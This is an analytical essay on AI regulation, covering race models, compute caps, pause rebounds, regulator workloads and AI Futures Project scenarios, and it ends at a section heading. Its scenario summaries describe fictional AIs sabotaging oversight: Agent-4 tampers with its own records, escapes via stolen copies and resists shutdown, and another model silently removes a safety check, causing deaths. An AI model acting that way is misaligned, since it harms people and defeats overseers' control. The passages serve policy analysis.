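Compliance costs tend to reduce the number of developers. With fewer rivals, there is less pressure to cut corners, and inspectors have fewer companies to visit. But more people then rely on the same few models. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that a minor defect in such a model can spread to everything built on it.

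Restricting access to a model keeps dangerous capabilities from attackers, but also from defenders. In June, for example, people who were using Anthropic's models to repair software lost access to them. A restriction is most useful while attackers have no good substitute, and once a comparable model is free to download, the restriction mainly hurts people who obey the law.

Work can also move to another country, or to open models that nobody can withdraw. This raises the risk if the developers who take over are less careful than the ones who stopped. Hardware is not much of an obstacle, because the five best-resourced Western developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* by the research institute Epoch AI. A rule that covers chips is harder to escape than one that names companies.

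Finally, a rule changes who holds power over AI. Licensing can stop one company from gaining unchecked control, but the licensing office then decides who may compete, and a government could use licences to reward allies. Nationalisation would give a single government both the technology and the job of policing it. Such a change might reduce the risk of an accident while making it easier to seize power, and there is no agreed way to weigh one risk against the other. Researchers mostly model one or two of these effects at a time.

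### A race in which everyone fears disaster

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how competition affects safety effort. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
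- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions cost speed.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The enmity *e* is 0 if teams don't care who wins, and 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The next step is to find the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose all of them choose *s*, and one considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams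 stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

With *n* teams, each team chooses total safety if µ is at least *en*. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*). If µ and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50 per cent chance of disaster, while five teams choose 0.2 and face an 80 per cent chance. Safety falls as teams are added because a team cares about its own precautions only in the races it would win, which is one race in five when there are five teams.

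Armstrong and colleagues did not include a mandatory minimum level of safety, but suppose a law sets a floor *f* that binds every team. A floor below µ/(*en*) changes nothing, because teams already exceed it. With a higher floor, every team chooses exactly *f*. Each would like to go lower but can't, and a team that went higher alone would lose too many races. A floor of 0.6 for five teams would halve the chance of disaster, from 80 to 40 per cent. Each team would still win one race in five, and its expected payoff would triple from 0.04 to 0.12. Developers in such a race should therefore want the law, provided that it binds their rivals too.

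The model's weak point is measurement, because *s* is the true chance of avoiding disaster, while a real law can only require things like audits and tests. A developer that learns to pass the tests may be no safer.

A sudden rule will usually cover only some of the teams. If there are two teams, again with µ and *e* at 1, and a floor of 0.8 applies to only one, the other team's best choice is to raise its safety from 0.5 to about 0.69, because it now has a head start and less reason to take risks. The chance of disaster falls from 50 to 27 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if the floor covered both.

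This result is better than critics of unilateral rules would expect, but it assumes that the unregulated team fears disaster as much as its rival does. If it instead dismisses the danger and keeps its safety at 0.2 whatever happens, the careful team would choose 0.4 without any law, and the chance of disaster would be about 74 per cent. A floor of 0.8 on the careful team raises that to 75 per cent, because the reckless team now wins 92 per cent of the time. Requiring total safety raises it to 78 per cent. These increases are small because the risk was already so high, but the rule now increases risk instead of reducing it. The case for a one-country rule therefore depends heavily on how the rival would react.

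Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, µ at 2 and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capabilities, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if all capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. This is a problem for laws like the FRONTIER Act, which would make developers publish a report on every new model. A regulator could reduce the problem by collecting sensitive details about capabilities in private. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

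### RAND's models of the United States and China

Two RAND studies apply game theory to the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. Cooperation between the United States and China would produce the most economic growth, but in the game's equilibrium they sabotage each other.

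Root then adds three complications that each make the rivalry less stable: "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds of play, and the option of striking first. The outlook improves only when Root includes growing risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control or the spread of the technology. These shared risks could create the conditions for a nonproliferation agreement.

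RAND's earlier study shows how a shared risk can have this effect. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

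(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains by racing while the other holds back. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, which makes this gain 16. If both countries put the cost at 10, both race and get 50 each, instead of the 60 each they would have got at the baseline pace. If a frightening incident convinces both that the cost is 20, neither wants to accelerate first. They are then in a coordination game with two stable outcomes, one where both go slowly and one where both race.

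A warning shot could therefore make an agreement possible without bringing it about. Each country would still race if it expected the other to, so Abraham and colleagues stress ways to verify that a rival is keeping its word. The warning shot must also raise both governments' estimates of the cost. If Washington put the cost at 20 and Beijing still put it at 10, Beijing would keep racing, and Washington would therefore race too.

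In this model, the United States can't reduce the expected damage, *c*, by slowing down alone, because one racing country causes all of it and a second adds nothing. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that could change their result. If the second racer added more than 16 to the expected damage, the United States would do better to hold back even while China raced. A second racer could plausibly add that much if each frontier developer is a separate chance of losing control, but not if the risk comes mainly from whoever finishes first.

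Abraham and colleagues are more hopeful than Root about repeated play. In their version, countries earn something each round until AGI arrives and ends the game, so cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI seems distant. With *c* at 10, the temptation to race is 16 − 10 = 6. If each round has a 10 per cent chance of producing AGI, cooperation holds only if going slowly together earns each country at least 0.67 more per round than racing alone would. At a 50 per cent chance, the minimum rises to 6. Since racing probably earns more in the short run, even the lower figure may be hard to reach without an outside reward or penalty.

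In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the dangers of racing to superintelligence already outweigh the benefits of winning. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, they say, then racing towards it risks a great-power war, loss of control and the erosion of liberal democracy. The advantage that motivates the race therefore also makes it dangerous. They call this a trust dilemma, which corresponds to Abraham and colleagues' coordination game. The disagreement is about the size of *c*, which game theory cannot settle.

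### How much time a compute cap buys

The race models treat speed as a choice between two paces, but the delay from a cap on compute (the computing power used to train models) can be estimated in years. Developers improve models by using more compute and by finding better algorithms and data, which give the same ability for less compute. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency.

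Suppose training compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, or 144-fold in two years. If a government freezes training compute, only the algorithms improve, and the same 144-fold growth takes *t* years, where 3^*t* = 144. That gives *t* = ln 144 / ln 3, or about 4.5 years, so the freeze delays two years' progress by about 2.5 years.

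Current estimates change this considerably. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute grows by a factor of 5 each year, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6. Estimates for algorithmic progress vary far more. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a factor of about 3.5 a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a factor of about 3 in data on the cost of running models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, and calls the evidence shoddy. The table uses 5 for compute.

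| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Time to make two years' progress with compute frozen | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 3 times | 4.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | 3.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 50 times | 2.8 years | 0.8 years |

The growth of compute matters much less. With algorithms at 10, raising it from 4 to 6 lengthens the delay only from 1.2 to 1.6 years. Compute growth may also slow without a cap, because bigger data centres take longer to plan and build, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues. A cap would then cause a shorter delay than the table shows.

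MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate, about 60× per year. It tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute, and some of those models were probably trained on the outputs of stronger ones. If a cap stopped frontier models from improving, other developers would have no newer models to copy. The figure is therefore a better guide to how quickly existing abilities spread than to how quickly new ones appear.

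That spread is a serious problem for a rule with a fixed threshold, such as the FRONTIER Act's 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10,000 advanced chips today will need only about 1,000 in two years, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). At that rate, the compute needed would fall ten-thousandfold in a little over eight years. If algorithms became 10 times as efficient each year, it would take four. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that rules based on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

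The table also assumes that researchers find better algorithms just as quickly under a cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) supports this. It catalogues past innovations and estimates how much compute each took to develop and how many would have been possible under various caps. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

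But some improvements help much more at large scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in one 30 times larger. Researchers limited to small runs might discover such an idea and not realise how valuable it is. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models algorithmic progress as so dependent on compute that halving the growth of compute also halves the pace of AI progress.

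If a freeze cut algorithmic improvement from 10-fold a year to about 3.2-fold (half as fast on a logarithmic scale), two years' progress would take 6.8 years, a delay of 4.8 years instead of 1.4. A government considering a cap would learn more from finding out how much a freeze slows algorithmic progress than from measuring compute growth more accurately.

### The rebound after a pause

The delay can disappear when the cap ends. If a two-year cap limits only training runs and factories keep making chips, developers could then immediately use 16 times as much compute under the first set of rates (4²), or 25 times as much under Epoch AI's (5²). The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5 times a year, so new hardware alone would support roughly a 6-fold increase. Developers could cover some of the rest by training for longer and moving chips from other work.

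People who work on AI risk call this stored-up capacity an overhang. They fear that several years of progress would arrive in a few months, with too little time for testing. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes. In one, a developer catches up fully with where it would have been without the pause. In the other, it resumes at its old speed and stays behind by the length of the pause. The result would probably fall between these, since very large training runs also take engineering experience that developers would not have gained. A blog post called *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* found no comparable rebound in history. This is only mildly reassuring, because governments have seldom banned progress in one technology while its main input kept getting cheaper.

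A rebound is not necessarily harmful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the risk of having a model of a given ability, which builds up each month, from the risk of moving to a more capable one. In its main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.028 to total risk exposure while the developer waits, because the first model is fairly safe. It then reduces exposure by 0.201 after development resumes, because the developer has more compute and spends less time at the dangerous levels of ability. Later pauses are less beneficial because the developer waits with a more dangerous model, and a pause that starts after month 12.8 increases total risk.

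In this model, the benefit comes from the fast catch-up that other writers fear. The result assumes that moving twice as fast doubles the monthly danger from each advance, so the total danger from those advances stays the same. If the monthly danger more than doubles, as it might if testers can't keep up, the catch-up could make the pause harmful. Regulators could limit the problem by lifting a cap in steps, or by restricting chip production as well as training.

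Kolt and colleagues also favour early action, drawing an analogy with epidemics. A lockdown helps most before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it, and the case for one can weaken as the evidence improves. The analogy fits dangerous capabilities that spread and can't be recalled, but it fits a pause less well because pausing too early may use up political support before there is much danger to reduce.

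### Which warnings a regulator reads

A sudden rule can also overload the agency that enforces it. A duty to report incidents within 72 hours could bring in a large number of reports before the agency had hired anyone to read them. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates an agency that can handle only half of its workload. In an average month, the agency receives 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and 5 from experts. Each report has a cost to investigate, a potential damage and an "accessibility", meaning how easily someone could run into the problem or exploit it. The report's priority is log(1 + accessibility × damage).

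The study compared four ways of choosing reports and ran each one 100 times. Each run covered 15 months, and the agency spent the first three learning how much work to expect.

| How the agency chooses | Average potential damage of the reports it handles | Who loses attention |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 181 | Experts, especially on alignment and interpretability |
| At random | 205 | Much the same |
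| Highest priority first | 559 | Ordinary users |
| Priority, balanced across types of risk | 458 | Ordinary users, but less so |

The gap widened when Cebrian and colleagues let sources send more reports if they got attention and fewer if they were ignored. Experts came to dominate the reporting, and problems with security and alignment declined, while problems with content moderation and user experience came back. An agency in this position might see fewer complaints from the public and wrongly conclude that the public had fewer problems.

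Much of this follows from the model's inputs. Cebrian and colleagues scaled the damage in expert reports by 500 and in users' reports by 100, so a rule based on damage was bound to favour experts. They also assumed that ordinary users would never report a security or alignment problem, although their paper describes online communities that collected hundreds of ways around ChatGPT's safeguards.

Their test on real data has a similar weakness. They used about 152,000 ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic content, and estimated the damage with software that scores offensive language. Sorting by priority did bring the highest-scoring conversations forward, but a polite request for help with a pathogen would probably have scored close to zero. An agency could guard against this fairly cheaply by also investigating a random sample of low-priority reports.

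### Whether such models assume their conclusions

Critics can make the same complaint about the race models. Armstrong and colleagues assume that precautions always slow development, so competition is bound to reduce safety in their model. If customers preferred safer AI, or if well-controlled AI were easier to improve, developers might compete on safety. Abraham and colleagues assume that faster development is more dangerous, and their game changes if the country that comes second gains more by copying than the first gains by inventing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, rejects the usual choice of game.

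The usual reply is that a model's assumptions are at least explicit, while an argument in ordinary prose makes the same sort of assumptions but they are harder to find. Abraham and colleagues list eleven assumptions that could change their results. Two officials who disagree about slowing down can use the inequality to find out whether they disagree about the size of the danger, the value of coming first or the advantage that racing gives.

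Models also produce results that their builders did not expect. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information made the race in their model more dangerous. It also isn't obvious from the model's rules that a minimum safety level for one team could make its unregulated rival more careful. Anyone who doubts such a result can check the algebra and challenge the assumption behind it.

This defence covers only the assumptions that somebody has written down. None of the race models includes a legislature that drafts the rule badly because it is frightened, or an agency that lacks the staff to enforce it. No one has measured enmity, or the safety level that a developer would choose without a law. The 27 per cent figure for a floor on one of two teams is therefore useless as a forecast. A government could, however, investigate whether a foreign developer would relax or race harder if American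 companies had to slow down.

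## Written scenarios built around a policy change

A written scenario can include the legislatures and agencies that the race models leave out, because its writer has to decide what each of them does next. The best-known scenarios about AI policy come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. They cover superintelligence, AI that is smarter than humans in every way, and what governments do shortly before it arrives.

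### Writing the story in which the policy works

The AI Futures Project explained its method in an October 2025 blog post, *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. Someone who favours a policy writes a plausible story in which that policy makes the world better. After each event the writer asks what happens next, and whether anyone in the story could do better by acting differently. If the story reaches a good ending only because a company or a government ignores its own interests, the policy has a weak point.

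The post tries this on a law that makes AI developers pay for the damage their systems cause:

1. Congress passes the law in 2026.
2. In 2027 a leading American company uses a model called Agent-4 internally, which speeds up its AI research fifty-fold. The company can't tell whether Agent-4 is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its makers intended.
3. A Chinese rival is two months behind.
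4. If the company keeps using Agent-4, it may lose control of it. If it shuts Agent-4 down, it loses the lead.

The law may have prevented some risky releases in earlier years, but it has little effect on this choice, because nobody outside the company has been harmed yet and the courts might not survive a real loss of control to award compensation.

A supporter of liability can reply that the main danger is criminals misusing AI, in which case courts survive and the law works. The AI Futures Project accepts this reply, since the argument is then about which future is more plausible, and also accepts that liability could be a useful part of a bigger package. The test is set in the world where liability is weakest. In the Hugging Face breach, an identifiable company suffered damage and could sue, so a liability law could have applied.

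The method's best result came when the group drafted its next scenario, in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development. The writers noticed that much of the technology for checking such a pause did not exist, so they added to the scenario a crash programme to build it, named after Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up Covid vaccines. They also gave this technology a higher priority in their real policy advice.

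One reader of the post objected that a story in which everyone follows their incentives can mislead, because leaders often act on ego or whim. The June 2026 export-control directive supports this objection, since a writer reasoning from incentives would probably not have invented it.

### AI 2027 and its two endings

*AI 2027*, which the group published in April 2025, has two endings that depend on one decision. In October 2027, a leak reveals that researchers at OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, suspect Agent-4 of working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it.

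In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee keeps using the AI, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee stops using it. According to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), the government then centralises computing power, brings in outside researchers and has OpenBrain return to designs whose reasoning people can read. The company builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. China's superintelligence is weaker and misaligned, and the United States gives it resources in space in exchange for its cooperation.

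Neither ending depends on a new law. A few people in one room make the policy breakthrough, and even the better ending leaves them in charge of the world's most powerful technology, which the authors also consider a bad outcome.

The team has since clarified that 2027 was its single most likely year for superhuman AI, not its median. When a forecast spreads probability over decades, the most likely year can still have more than half the probability after it. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AI doing all AI research was the end of 2028. He also concedes that Agent-4 gives up too easily in the slowdown ending, since a model that capable would probably resist.

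Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026 and something like the dispute over Fable. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. Correct predictions about the technology of 2026 are also weak evidence that the scenario's endings get the politics right.

### Several developers at once

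AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two assumptions. OpenBrain now has two American rivals only a month behind, and Agent-4 fights back.

In the spring of 2027, one rival's model removes a safety check while updating a hospital network's software, and four patients die of overdoses. The model had detected the danger but did not report it. Protests follow, and Congress passes a long-debated bill that makes developers hand over their best models for government testing. In October, the president orders Agent-4 and a rival's model to test each other. The results are unclear because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, but the president has it shut down anyway. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to move most of OpenBrain's computing power to the rival.

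By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy. It spreads further copies online and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen accept, and Iran bombs a data centre. To avoid war, the leading AIs agree to divide the universe, with a quarter for humanity. The public sees only an arms control treaty. Because the technology to verify the treaty isn't ready, governments at first enforce it by shutting down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

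In the story, Congress responds within about two months to the four hospital deaths, the kind of warning shot many advocates expect. The real Congress had still not passed a frontier safety law more than four months after the Hugging Face breach. Kokotajlo himself thinks the story's politics are a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says players in the group's tabletop exercises often produce something similar.

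The story's writer, named only as Steven, concludes that competition makes companies release strong models earlier, so the public learns sooner what the models can do and pushes harder for oversight. Competition also leaves each company less time for safety. In the story, the first effect outweighs the second, partly because one company succeeds at alignment. Steven admits to being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, and a more pessimistic writer could have reached a much worse ending with the same rivals and laws.

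### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, in July 2026. Its six authors recommend a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. They predict what would happen if governments adopted the deal, but do not predict that governments will adopt it. They compare Plan A with four alternatives, labelled B, C, D and S. Plan S is a complete halt.

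In the 2028 presidential campaign, both candidates keep facing questions about AI and try out increasingly dramatic answers. The two countries reach their deal in 2029. Without it, AI would have automated all AI research in 2030. tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'* quotes Kokotajlo as expecting that an American president will one day panic about AI. He wants ideas like Plan A to be familiar by then.

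He thinks both governments would have a selfish reason to agree, because a superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, could turn on the country that built it. He compares the situation to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly while the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb project (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He imagines hundreds of officials on each side in daily contact, changing the rules as they learn.

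The deal rests on four principles:

- **Buy time.** Governments forbid the runaway progress that could follow once AI systems do AI research.
- **Open research.** Companies publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres. Customers' conversations and the models' weights stay private.
- **Spread AI widely.** Dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders.
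- **Keep it reversible.** If the deal collapses, governments destroy the computing power built since it began.

The plan needs no world regulator, because each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check that it did. The dates below come partly from ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*.

| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China stop training new models. People can still use existing ones. |
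| By 2030 | Most countries have joined a consortium that oversees AI development. |
| 2030–2035 | Companies resume training, up to the level of the best human experts. |
| 2035–2039 | The ceiling stays in place while researchers work on alignment. |
| From 2040 | Governments relax the ceiling and allow superintelligence. |

Change is slower here than in the race, but still fast. The economy grows by about 85 per cent in a year by 2032–33, and governments then limit it to doubling once a year. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work. The rest live on a "citizen's dividend" of roughly a million dollars a year each, paid for by AI and robots.

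### Finding the chips

Plan A would fail if either country could train a superintelligence in secret. About 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo recorded in late July. The plan's target is to track 98.5 per cent of chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026).

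Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. Centres that train AI would also have to publish basic facts about their training runs and prove that they run the code they claim to. The verification devices would take one or two years to develop. The first ones would cost several billion dollars, and they would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

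If the world had 20 million advanced chips, the remaining 1.5 per cent would still be 300,000. The authors expect a secret project to fall behind because everyone else would also be making progress, with far more chips. They consider a Chinese project hidden under a hydroelectric dam and conclude that it would probably fail. Under a complete halt, however, the same hidden chips could be enough to take the lead. This is one of their better arguments for continuing slowly instead of stopping.

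Under mutually assured compute destruction, companies and countries keep their computing power, but each side can destroy the newest part of the other's. One method is to give the rival control of a switch in each new data centre. Another is to build new data centres in countries the rival can reach, so American companies might build in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Destroying a data centre there would be less likely to start a war than bombing one in Nevada.

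The 2040 date comes largely from two estimates. The plan assumes it would take about ten years before someone could hide enough computing power to matter. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade, but he finds it plausible that vast numbers of trustworthy expert-level AIs could do it in a few years. The plan therefore calls for building such AIs by the mid-2030s and leaves the rest of the decade for their research. If they fail, governments may extend the pause indefinitely, but the extension would start just as chips became hard to find, which would make the pause harder to enforce.

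### The authors' own odds

The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of adoption. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if it is adopted. These estimates imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that governments adopt the plan and the world avoids catastrophe. He compares the plan to Russian roulette and recommends it because he thinks every alternative is worse. Metaculus forecasters gave a 9 per cent chance to a US–China agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029, which is compatible with the adoption estimate because the plan's deal could come later.

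By the end of July Kokotajlo had changed his mind about what should happen first. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it. This order would let Congress start without a treaty. He suggests, for instance, that companies might have to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research. He expects an American slowdown to slow Chinese developers too, since they largely build on American advances. His proposal depends heavily on that expectation, because in the race models a rule that binds one side works best when the other side also becomes more careful.

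### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that a failed deal could be worse than none. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that if the deal broke down, the chips built during the pause would let the race resume much faster (an "overhang"). An optimist could lose far more by taking this risk than someone who already thinks that extinction is nearly certain.

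An optimist and a pessimist could disagree widely about how likely a deal must be to hold before it is worth accepting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the optimist puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent without a deal, 5 per cent if a deal holds and 40 per cent if it collapses. On those estimates, a deal lowers the risk only if it has more than about an 86 per cent chance of holding. A pessimist who puts the same three risks at 60, 15 and 90 per cent should accept any deal with more than a 40 per cent chance of holding.

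Plan A relies on mutually assured compute destruction to remove the extra chips, but this would not remove knowledge. Under the plan, companies publish every new algorithm, and the consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* notes that a country that broke the deal could use all the banned algorithms at once. By then, many more companies and countries could also join the race.

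Open research has a similar drawback while the deal holds. In one episode of *AI 2040*, a company finds a promising way to make AIs learn on the job. Other companies and nonprofits notice at once, and people debate in public whether to allow it. Secret projects, if there are any, learn the idea without doing the research. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* still supports openness, because outsiders could learn which practices are dangerous and stop them.

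Some critics compared the chip rules to a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the United States already regulates addictive medicines in much the same way. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, yet a month's supply of the sedative Xanax costs about $14. This comparison is a good answer to the charge that inspections lead to tyranny, but it fails for the shutdown switch, because no foreign government can close an American pharmacy.

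Other objections concern the politics. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the plan as a bit like a fairy tale in which leaders set aside self-interest. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he was aiming for careful analysis, not persuasion. In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, he says it is worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen.

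A reader of AI Futures Project's launch post, also called *AI 2040*, raised a more specific objection. If voters are frightened and candidates compete to sound tough, the government might take over the AI companies. The reader doubts that any government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. This objection is strong because in the group's own story about competing developers, the president forcibly moves one company's computing power to another. Government ownership might also make a treaty easier to sign than it would be with dozens of companies, but make the openness the plan requires harder to accept.

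The ending of *AI 2040* has also drawn criticism. After 2040, people hand much of the work of governing superintelligence to AIs they trust. In an Alignment Forum discussion, one author agreed that it may be very hard to make AIs wise enough for this and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

### Whether stories improve judgement

Even professional forecasters can judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a simpler one it contains, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The average estimates were 0.14 per cent for the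 suspension and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together, although the two can't both happen unless the suspension does.

Writing several stories does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which experts imagined in detail how Canada's and Japan's futures might unfold. Afterwards they gave many of the outcomes higher probabilities, so that their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 per cent. The effect was largest among open-minded experts, who usually forecast better, because they could imagine every story coming true.

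Suppose an expert gives four such outcomes 60, 20, 15 and 5 per cent. After reading a vivid story about each of the last three, the expert raises those to 35, 30 and 20 per cent, which brings the total to 145. Scaling the total back to 100 lowers the most likely outcome from 60 to 41 per cent, although the expert has learned no new facts.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges much of this. It warns that writers can become too confident in a story they have worked out in detail, and that anchoring on one scenario is perhaps the method's biggest risk. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) likewise finds anchoring more likely when planners use a single scenario. Public debate makes the problem worse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects most people to reduce the plan to a few sentences, such as "slow down" and "make a deal with China". That would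 leave out the conditions that make those sentences plausible.

Experiments on decisions are more encouraging than those on probabilities. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that management students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after building scenarios. That is usually an improvement, because most people's ranges are too narrow. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found in 2013 that scenario planning made management students less likely to be swayed by how a choice was worded.

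In three field experiments published in 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues asked transport experts to judge long-term investments before and after considering scenarios. The experts' overall confidence did not consistently rise or fall. They liked an investment more if it was useful in the scenario they had worked on, and less if it wasn't. After considering several scenarios, they tended to prefer investments that left room to change course. An official who had read only Plan A might therefore overvalue whatever works in that scenario.

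A study of companies found a larger benefit, but its design is weaker. In 2008, René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum rated how well large firms prepared for the future, and they checked the firms' results in 2015. The best-prepared firms were 33 per cent more profitable than average, and their market value had grown 200 per cent more. But well-run firms may both plan more and earn more, and scenarios were only part of the preparation.

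Stories can also change decisions without improving them. In an American experiment from 1982, salespeople told some householders about the benefits of cable television and asked others to imagine enjoying them. About 20 per cent of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47 per cent of the second. A vivid account of a successful treaty might persuade a president in the same way.

All this supports a narrow use of scenario scrutiny. If a proposal fails in every story its supporters can write, it has a real problem. But success in a single story is only weak evidence for a proposal, because the same people chose both the policy and the world's response to it. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point by comparison with builders, saying that a city should ask for a blueprint but that having one doesn't entitle a firm to the contract.

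One remedy is to have different people write the scenario and the policy. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties into five futures and deliberately leaves out any action by the British government. Officials can then add a policy to each future, and the scenario writers have had no chance to favour it. Another remedy is for people who favour rival policies to publish scenarios of their own. In the post *Plan A*, Larsen (2026), who co-wrote the plan, says nobody has publicly worked through the alternatives in nearly as much depth, and asks for more scenarios.

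Comparing even two stories can help in judging which preparations are worth funding. The verification devices are essential to Plan A, and in the story of the competing developers they would have let governments avoid shutting down 90 per cent of AI computing power. They would be wasted if neither the United States nor China let inspectors in. Spending a few billion dollars on them still looks like a reasonable bet, even to someone who believes neither story.

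## Exercises in which officials respond to an AI crisis

In a tabletop exercise, players decide what each government and company does, so the story can't depend on everyone sharing one writer's view of what is sensible, as a written scenario can. Officials, analysts and researchers have played through AI crises many times since 2020. The organisers of these exercises record what players try first and which powers they look for but don't have.

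### How a session runs

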